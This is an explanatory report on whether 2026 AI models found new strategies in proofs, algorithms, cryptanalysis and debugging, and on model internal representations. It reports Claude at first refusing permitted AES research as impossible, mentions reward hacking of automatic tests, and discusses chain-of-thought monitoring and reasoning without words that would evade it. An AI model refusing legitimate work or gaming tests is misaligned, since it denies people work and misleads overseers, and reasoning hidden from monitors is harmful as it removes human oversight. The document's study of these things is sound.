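Anthropic used Claude to make the readable edition, which is about 37 times shorter than the original. Most of the original's 17.5 million lines were evidently unnecessary, as one might expect from a process that keeps whatever passes the check. Contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes by 27 November, but the code the final theorem depends on shrank by only 1.5%. Dehaye, who used to work on the zeta function, still doesn't find the proof elegant.

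People understand little of the argument so far. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and symmetry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that nobody yet understood its many steps. In the same article, Maksym Radziwill of New York University complained that Alpöge's four-page note contained "nonsensical statements" and that the code doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

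### Short counterexamples

A short proof is much easier to judge. In December 2026 an internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense, maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. In ordinary three-dimensional space, for example, a rotation maps its own axis into itself. The model constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

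The counterexample takes five pages, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) credits the model with the paper and the Lean proof, and Anthropic's researchers with confirming the argument and improving its presentation. The proof passed all three independent checkers that the auditors ran. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class with less structure, so a negative answer was conceivable.

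On this account, people did little to guide the work. But there is no public figure for the number of attempts or the compute used, so we can't tell whether the five-page proof came from a single good idea or was the best of, say, 100,000 attempts. Because the proof is short, specialists should be able to say fairly soon whether the construction adapts the older ones or does something new.

The Jacobian conjecture gives slightly better evidence against blind search. It concerns polynomial maps, which move points according to polynomial formulas, such as the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²). A map's Jacobian at a point is a number that describes how the map stretches space near that point. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian is the same non-zero constant everywhere.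 The example above has Jacobian 1 everywhere, and its inverse takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

In July 2026, 87 years after the conjecture was posed, Anthropic's model Fable found a map that disproves it. The writer Alberto (2026) reports that the model worked alone, and quotes Tao's judgement that it was "highly unlikely" to have found the map by brute force. There are too many possible maps to test them all. A polynomial of degree 5 in three variables has 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 168. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to test.

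That rules out little beyond the crudest kind of search. A model that knew which families of maps were promising could still have tried thousands of them, which would be the mixture of knowledge and many attempts that Gowers described three weeks later. He knew about the Jacobian result when he wrote his essay and counted it as part of the pattern.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

Some of the successes appear to have used very little search. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to solve its ten August problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models succeed through sheer volume of search. However, an OpenAI employee whom Alberto quotes said that the company had tried other major problems without success. If the $2,000 covers only the solved problems, the whole search cost more, by an unknown amount.

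In July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops uses each link exactly twice, as the outlines of a cube's six faces do with its edges. The model's instructions were to spend at least eight hours on the problem, but it returned a proof after one. This is another general theorem, so models were not limited to finding counterexamples even before Gowers's essay. But that hour could have involved a lot of computation if many copies of the model ran in parallel.

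OpenAI's October release was much larger. Torres gives the total as 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. This is strong evidence that nobody guided most of those proofs step by step, as Alpöge guided Claude, but it shows little about how much search the proofs took, because one prompt can start a run of any length.

A prompt can also contain hints. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, writes that by September models could solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, including several she had failed to solve herself. In the typical prompt she describes, the user names the problem, suggests earlier work to build on and tells the model to keep trying. She considers the models' knowledge of all past mathematics key to their success, which is consistent with Gowers's view.

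Interpreting the 377 requires knowing how many problems the model attempted. If it tried 400, it can solve nearly anything of that difficulty. If it tried 40,000, it solved fewer than 1%, and the results would look more like the product of a very wide search. Either would be remarkable, but only a high success rate would suggest that the model usually knows which approach to take.

Work on elliptic curves is a clear case of better results from more search rather than better strategy. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + 17, and its known fractional solutions can be used to find others. For example, the straight line through the solutions (−2, 3) and (−1, 4) meets the curve again at (4, 9). The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29.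 AI-assisted searches beat that record in 2026, but they used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006.

### Does anything pass the test?

None of these results clearly passes Gowers's test. The elliptic curves fail because the method was known, and the unforced Navier–Stokes proof fails because it took an expected path. It is hard to assess whether the method in OpenAI's forced version is new, because the version's origins are disputed and the two proofs don't match. The invariant subspace counterexample is too recent to have led to anything else.

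The Riemann proof comes closest to passing. The theorem goes far beyond what people had proved, and the chain of theta lifts may well be a method nobody would have thought to try. People have also done plenty of follow-up work, but so far they have mostly shortened the code, whereas after 2016 they used the cap-set technique to solve other problems. To pass, the argument must also turn out to have a core that mathematicians can extract and reuse. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. If it reduces to a few surprising ideas, it will pass, although Alpöge will deserve part of the credit.

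Some smaller results show some signs of better strategy. The random chains of divisors in the primitive-sets proof soon had several other uses, and one expert found a piece of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis radically novel.

Gowers acknowledges that his test also has a weakness, since an idea that surprises every reader may still have been somewhere in the training data. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to less powerful models that have had limited exposure to the mathematical literature, and seeing what the problems they solve have in common.

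The best way to separate strategy from search would be to test an older model with the same search budget, but none of these cases includes that comparison. For Navier–Stokes, the test would run 10,000 copies of a model from early 2026 for 88 hours, with the same total of 130 billion tokens and the same way of sharing findings. The copies could use only literature from before September, so they couldn't look up the answer.

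If the older model also solved the problem, the size of the search would explain most of the achievement. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the newer model might have better judgement, know more mathematics or make fewer slips in long calculations. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the records of both runs, including the dead ends, to see whether the newer model tried different approaches or gave up on bad ones sooner.

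## What has been found in algorithms, code and debugging?

Automated searches were finding new programs before reasoning models existed, because a computer can run a candidate program and score it in seconds. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev treated writing a sorting routine as a game in which each move added one machine instruction and the reward depended on sorting correctly and quickly. Its routine for three numbers took 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. It saved the instruction in a step that found the smallest of A, B and C. Earlier comparisons had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the routine only had to find the smaller of A and B. AlphaDev kept the existing overall plan, a fixed series of comparisons, but found a shortcut that people had missed in heavily used code and that any programmer can follow.

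In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve used language models instead of a game-playing network. The models proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each version, and the best versions became starting points for more changes. Such a system also keeps versions that exploit a flaw in the test, a form of reward hacking. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, so applying it twice to multiply 4 × 4 matrices takes 49. Evolving programs by score was an old technique, and people had long used computers to look for formulas like Strassen's, but the formula AlphaEvolve found was new.

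### Sums of three numbers and shortest paths

The algorithms of 2026 overturned beliefs about how fast two problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes the textbook method about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had sped up both methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Computer scientists came to assume that no larger speedup was possible, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

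Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions in October by solving 3SUM in n^1.9992 time and APSP in n^2.9995 time. An internal Claude model found the central algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

The algorithm solves a simpler problem to which earlier researchers had already reduced the other two. Suppose a travel company has N guides and N tourists, who between them speak D languages, and it wants to know how many languages certain pairs have in common. Checking one pair takes about D steps. Fast matrix multiplication handles all N² pairs together, but it needs at least N² steps even if the company cares about only some of them. Claude's algorithm carries out part of a matrix multiplication:

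1. A known method splits the large multiplication into smaller ones, splits those again and so on, which produces a branching tree of calculations. Each split uses a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications.
2. The method combines the results at the ends of the branches, called leaves, into the answers for all the pairs.
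3. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to an answer the company wants.

The third step saves work because most leaves contribute to many answers. Without this sharing, the wanted answers could together need nearly all the leaves, since each answer draws on many. At each split, one of Schönhage's two products leads to relatively few leaves, while the other increases the number of answers that share each leaf. By balancing the two, Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that N²/√D wanted answers need only about N²/D^(1/18) leaves, which is fewer than the number of pairs.

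None of this makes programs run faster today. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than n², and halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors, which are "enormous" according to the paper. The main version of the algorithm also requires N to be at least D¹⁸, so a company with four languages would need about 69 billion guides.

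The result is still informative about strategy. Nobody who tried had found any fixed saving in the exponent, however small, so the hard part was finding an idea that worked at all. The exponents will probably improve, since Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention slightly better ones that they left out to keep the paper simple.

They call the idea "a simple algebraic technique" and say in a footnote that they had earlier tried similar approaches with other formulas, including a well-known family from 1990, without success. Most fast methods for multiplying matrices don't work well with this kind of pruning, but Schönhage's older formula has the right properties. So two leading experts had the general plan but lacked the right formula. On the hint test, "try Schönhage's formula" is a very short hint, although they would still have had to prove that the wanted answers share enough leaves. Others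 understood the argument well enough to rework it in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), which appeared the same month.

A large search doesn't seem to explain the discovery. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead produced an algorithm that makes the problem easier. The session ran without human input and used 16 million output tokens, whereas OpenAI's agents used about 8,000 times as many on Navier–Stokes. The employee was trying the model on several open problems, so there may have been failed sessions too. But moving from the assigned task to a much more important one usually takes good judgement.

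The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved later that month. A few days into the month, a long-standing bound was also beaten for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Calculating the transform directly takes about n² operations, while the fast method that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 takes about n log n, or roughly 100 times fewer for 1,024 samples, according to IEEE's *Fft*. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer than n log n steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November the company proved that the best possible figure for the Fourier transform is about n√log n in the standard model, where a circuit can only add numbers and multiply them by constants, as Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal,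 OpenAI Claims*.

For a billion samples, log₂ n is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so a hidden constant six times as large as the ordinary method's would cancel the whole gain. The November proof's contribution on strategy is its lower limit. A search can find a faster circuit, but showing that no still faster one exists takes an argument about all possible circuits.

### The attack on HAWK

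HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

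The scheme's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. A lattice can have symmetries, movements that carry it onto itself, as a quarter turn does to squared paper. Mythos found a symmetry that nobody had exploited and that makes the search for the key much shorter. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had believed. Longer keys are a serious problem for HAWK because its main attraction was its efficiency.

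Two years of review missed this, even though earlier research had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would permit an attack. That research left open whether this could be done in HAWK's lattice. A lack of expertise isn't an obvious explanation, since Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Léo Ducas, a specialist in lattices, as one of the designers. The Anthropic researcher, by contrast, was not an expert in the subject and mostly helped with project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

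The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack extends well-known tools by applying them much more thoroughly, and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. He also thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, especially the newer ones, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain to be found.

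Anthropic's account of the discovery suggests another reason. Two agents looked into the key idea, and the first rejected it as infeasible before the second found a way to make it work. A human reviewer who also judged it infeasible could easily have moved on, with nobody else working on the idea that week. If so, the advantage came from having several capable workers on one neglected question.

Discouragement played a larger part in the company's second attack, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptographers study weakened versions of AES, and this attack was on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. At first Claude refused to work on the problem, saying improvement was impossible. In one early run it reported finding nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied several times that the aim was new research worth publishing.

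After three more days the model found what it called a Möbius bridge. The best earlier attack compared calculated values with a huge table, and at one stage had to try 256 possibilities for each comparison. The new method calculates a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip that guess, though the fingerprint takes longer to calculate. With some further savings, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before but still far too slow to carry out.

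Green considers the AES result much less interesting than the HAWK attack because it speeds up an impractical attack from 2013. On the question of strategy, though, the fingerprint looks more like a new method than anything in the HAWK attack does. Finding it took about a billion tokens of output. A person made the decision to keep looking, and the model had apparently learned experts' pessimism along with their knowledge.

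### How programmers and agents look for faults

A new debugging strategy would be a new way of finding the fault rather than repairing it. How people search for faults is fairly well documented. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed 12 professionals working on 17 problems for a total of 11 hours. The developers alternated between reading code and running it, and learned just enough about the program to fix the fault. Programmers in earlier interviews had often described debugging as testing hypotheses, but these developers mostly worked from vague theories that they refined as they went. They also asked colleagues and looked through the history of changes to the code.

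Few studies compare people and models directly. *ELABORATION* (2025) found that people still identified errors in competition programs more precisely than automatic debugging did. In *DePro*, Parvez, Imran and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to correct 100 faulty programs from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The model needed 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 3.68 for the users who wrote the programs. The comparison favors the model because the team chose users who had failed repeatedly, but GPT-5 is well behind current models.

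Two competitive programmers then compared the approaches. People tested boundary cases, reasoned backwards from the error or reorganised their solution. GPT-5 usually made small edits close to the failure, and sometimes repeated a fix that hadn't worked. Their similarity ratings averaged 3.76 across the ten problems, on a scale from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). GPT-5 needed the most attempts (4.2) on the problem with the lowest rating (1.9). People found that problem hardest too, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the model did better by working differently from people.

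The evidence on the order in which programmers and coding agents read code comes from separate studies, which measured eye movements and file requests, and these are too different to compare. *EyeMulator* (2025) used eye tracking and found that programmers' eyes jump between declarations, parameters and the statements that control a program's flow, instead of moving evenly down the page. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 agent runs and recorded which parts of files the agents opened. Claude Opus 4.6 used a command that fetches a chosen range of lines for 6.9% of its reads, and Opus 5 used it for 57.7%. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) found in 2,500 runs that successful and failed agents differed in which functions they selected, while their choice of files explained little.

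In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 one-line faults in short programs and gave three agents a description of what each program should do. The agents located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults just by reading the code, without instrumentation, meaning tools that show what a program does as it runs.

The team also rewrote the programs to make them harder to follow without changing what they did. When given an interactive debugger, which pauses a program so the user can inspect it line by line, the agents used it in at most 6.2% of runs on these programs. More often they ran a short test script or simply answered. Encouraging two of the agents to gather evidence from running code removed just over 60% of their remaining errors, but the extra work multiplied token use by 15 to 27 across the three agents.

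Professionals use breakpoints and print statements largely because it is hard to keep track of a running program in one's head. Agents that can do without them have an unusual ability, at least on small programs, though every programmer learns to read code and work out what it will do. The original programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long, and the study had no human group, so we don't know how much better the agents were than a careful person.

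Agents vary widely in how many steps they take. With the same basic tools, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by no more than one percentage point. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or how often the agent ran tests, so agents can evidently reach the same success rate in quite different ways. The habits associated with success are much the same as those a programming teacher would recommend. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that successful runs balanced exploring, explaining, fixing and testing, while failed ones repeated the same actions.

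The debugging procedures documented in these studies were all familiar to programmers, though agents carried them out faster and over more code. But the studies' methods would probably not have detected a new procedure. Badertdinov and Golubev's software sorts each action into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing, so the totals would mostly hide an unfamiliar procedure made of familiar actions. A better study would give programmers and agents the same bugs and record every step. Experts who didn't know which records came from agents could then pick out any sequence of steps they would never have thought of.

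### Faults that nobody has reported

Agents fix far fewer faults when nobody tells them what is wrong. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), five agents fixed about 96% of faults in interactive software when they had a description of the fault, but 35% to 51.5% when they had to find the fault themselves. *SWE-sweep* (2026) also identifies finding the fault as the hardest part. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9% on *SWE-sweep* in the better of two setups.

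People and agents differ most clearly in which faults they find. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025 and collected 2,457 faults that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then asked agents to look for faults in the original code. The best agent found 20.8% of the faults the maintainers had fixed. The agents also reported faults that matched none of the maintainers' fixes, and a panel of models confirmed 84% of these as real. The panel's verdicts largely agreed with a human grader's.

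| Type of fault | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons | 19% | 10% |
| Incomplete handling of inputs | 8% | 18% |

The agents also resembled one another. Among faults of the same type, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as they did with the maintainers' fixes.

The way the agents searched may explain this more simply than a kind of attention that people lack. Maintainers often learn about a fault because the software fails for someone, whereas these agents read through the code a few files at a time, a procedure that people chose for them. When Paina and colleagues let agents organise their own audit of a whole project, the agents found less than 1% of the maintainers' faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a similar division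 of labour in code review, where people were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain and agents could keep checking for subtle faults without tiring. A programmer who patiently read every line might well find the same faults, but few projects could afford to pay for that.

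## Do models form internal representations that people do not use?

An unfamiliar strategy may not be visible in what a model does, so researchers also study the activity inside the network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that tracks something, such as the last digit of a number or the safety of a king in chess. Researchers record the activations for many inputs, look for a pattern and propose what it stands for. They then test the proposal, because a network can contain a pattern that plays no part in its answers. They delete the pattern, or copy it in from a different input, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

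The case for superhuman strategies in open-ended work depends on models forming representations that are unfamiliar to people, better, and useful beyond the task that produced them. An unfamiliar pattern may be no better than what people use, or it may be better at one task and useless for everything else.

### Addition by rotation

The clearest example of an unfamiliar procedure comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) studied networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Their main network added numbers from 0 to 112 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data it got the others right too, so it had learned a general method.

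The method turns numbers into angles. With only the numbers 0 to 6, for example, 3 + 6 = 9 wraps round to 2, and the network would calculate it like this:

1. Give each number an angle, at a seventh of a turn (51.4°) per unit. That puts 3 at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Add the angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for sines. Here the cosine comes to −0.22 and the sine to 0.97, which belong to 102.9°, the angle for 2.
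3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and that total. The right answer has no gap, so it scores 1.
4. Repeat with other rotation speeds and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | Score at 51.4° per unit | Score at 102.9° per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

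The second speed increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, a single speed would give a lead of only 0.0015, which helps explain why the network relied on five. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five speeds, the network's accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

People have known these identities for centuries, but nobody adds whole numbers this way. Adding normally and subtracting 7 when the total is too large is just as accurate and much simpler.

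### Arithmetic in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a similar procedure in three general language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added pairs of numbers below 100 without writing out any steps. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 98% of the sums right, and the other two got about 80%.

In these models, each number has a position on a line, which gives its rough size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and circles together form a kind of helix. The sum 37 + 25 can be found by adding angles. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36°, so 37 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, the same addition gives 223.2°, the position of 62.

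To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave one of the models, GPT-J, a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the helix's approximation of the activity for the right number. This pushed the model towards the correct answer 86% as strongly as copying in all of the actual activity for the right number. An approximation based on powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on) was only 37% as strong.

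Earlier research attributes arithmetic in such models to a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. Both accounts may be partly right, since a model that gets a fifth of these sums wrong may not follow one clean procedure. Either way, a model can write "37 + 25 = 62" as a schoolchild would but calculate the answer quite differently.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

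Chess is a better place to look for representations that improve on people's, because the best programs beat every grandmaster. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network, so anyone looking for new concepts has to filter out the familiar ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this in four stages:

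1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had considered. A candidate concept was a weighted sum of activations, using as few of them as possible, that consistently separated the chosen line from the worse ones.
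3. They checked that each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked that the concept was new. They extracted one set of basic patterns from the network's activity on grandmasters' games and another from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately. This removed another 27.1%.

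As a simplified example of the last stage, suppose a concept is the list (1, 2, 2). The human patterns can reproduce only the first two numbers, which leaves a squared error of 2² = 4. AlphaZero's patterns can reproduce only the last two, which leaves a squared error of 1² = 1, so the concept passes. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After that, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

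| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because this split of gains and losses implies at least 0.32. At 0.32, the improvement would still be unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is less decisive than the paper suggests.

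In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a bad trade. Here it leaves White better, but White would be losing without Black's earlier pawn move. Players know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but this combination surprised the grandmaster, who called another idea from the same concept useful but "not natural".

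This remains the best test of whether a machine's concept is both new and teachable, but it had no human control group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that players at this level look for such moves anyway. They did include a control when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions that illustrated the concept.

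The novelty test is also based on what grandmasters have played, so an idea they understand but rarely get to use could count as new. Still, the world's best players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first and more than half after studying the examples. At least in chess, a network can contain useful ideas that experts don't readily find.

### Does written reasoning drift from ordinary language?

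A reasoning model's written steps ought to make its strategies easier to identify than AlphaZero's, provided that the steps produce the answer and a reader can check them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the final answer doesn't ensure either condition.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes how the language itself can also change. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and penalising this made its output easier to read but hurt its performance. During an evaluation by METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the middle of a coding task. A commenter in the online discussion *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private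 code, since it repeats a word for no apparent reason, and thinks the model's style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human writing. However, OpenAI finds its models' reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor today.

Sullivan and Koller tested the effect by training three small base models on school arithmetic, either with RLVR or by having them imitate worked solutions. They then showed other language models part of each written solution, without the question, and had them guess its final answer. They counted the reasoning as more readable the more often the guesses matched that answer.

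| Model | Accuracy before RLVR | Accuracy after RLVR | Readability compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | Lower |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | Lower |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | About the same |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems. In another 41% of cases, its first answer was right but it kept writing and ended with a different one, so RLVR mostly taught it to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their language drifted. The difference remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so mistakes alone don't explain it. Reasoning from one copy of Llama was also harder for a separately trained copy to follow after RLVR than after imitation, and the same was true of Gemma, so the training evidently didn't lead the copies to a shared new language.

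The result comes from three models and one set of problems, so other differences between Qwen and the other two models could explain it. Unfamiliar language also doesn't imply an unfamiliar strategy. In one example, a trained Llama model did an ordinary sum in odd language, confusing the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't show that better reasoning requires stranger words, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that gets it wrong once in a million attempts has a drift of about 1.06, and one that gets it wrong once in a trillion has a drift of about 2.44, even if both reason in perfect English.

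### Hidden strategies and reasoning without words

A model's choice of strategy also leaves traces in its activations, which researchers can try to recover. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, add a short list of numbers, z, that the model chooses after reading a problem and uses while writing its answer. They train the model so that changing z changes its strategy, while keeping the overall mix of answers the same.

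The model can already produce the right mix while ignoring z. To address this, Altabaa and Lafferty give more weight to tokens that the original model found hard to predict, since these are often where it commits to a strategy. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens. One is an even choice between two methods, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the other 19 have 0.01 bits each. Weighting by uncertainty instead of equally raises the important token's share of the total weight from 5% to 84%.

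Altabaa and Lafferty tested this on tasks such as sorting lists and finding paths through grids, where they knew the possible strategies but didn't give the model any labels. The values of z came to match those strategies, and the same value produced the same strategy on different problems. They suggest that reinforcement learning could use z to explore strategies that a model rarely tries. The method has so far recovered only standard strategies. If it found a new one, someone would still have to work out what it was.

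A different kind of model could reason entirely in activations, feeding them straight back in instead of reducing them to one token at each step, as a reasoning model does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas 4,000 activations of 16 bits each could carry up to 64,000 bits. Such a model could in principle keep several unfinished ideas going at once. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes reasoning in human language as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can read it for signs of intent to misbehave. A model that reasoned entirely in activations would remove that opportunity.

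Reasoning without words would also make new strategies harder to recognise, because researchers would have to extract them from the model's internal representations, as Schut and colleagues did. But greater capacity doesn't guarantee better ideas. The language models that added 37 and 25 were already working without words, and they used a roundabout method for a simple sum.

### Do the representations carry over to other tasks?

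There is good evidence that networks form unfamiliar representations and some evidence, from chess, that these can be better than people's. There is much less evidence that they carry over to other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the rotation method in a very different kind of network, an image generator, but the task was again modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the method as elegant but specific to that task.

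Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well the helix accounts for GPT-J's other arithmetic:

| Task | Effect of copying in the helix, as a share of copying in all the activity |
|---|---|
| Subtracting 23 | 95% |
| Adding two numbers | 86% |
| Dividing by 5 and rounding down | 83% |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 68% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% |

The helix plays some part in all of these tasks, so the model reuses it. The helix explains less as the tasks move away from addition and subtraction, and all of them are arithmetic on small numbers.

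Representations can be fragile even within one game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The lower accuracy shows that human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers, but not that those layers contain unfamiliar ones. When they used a chess variant with a shuffled starting position, detection got 10–20% worse, which suggests that the network relied partly on memorised patterns.

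None of these studies involved an open-ended task, and the AlphaZero method would be hard to apply to one. The method required a search that ranked better and worse lines of play, a large collection of expert games for comparison, and a reliable way to score the grandmasters' answers. Forecasts could be scored reliably, though slowly, but there is no reliable way to score choices of research direction or even to rank the options.

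## Why are open-ended tasks harder to train on, and can the reward be extended to them?

Training by reward can improve a model only where something scores its attempts. Wei turned this into a "verifier's law" in 2025: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. The proofs and algorithms of 2026 fit the law well. The law implies that training on hard-to-check tasks will be harder, but it doesn't rule out progress on them.

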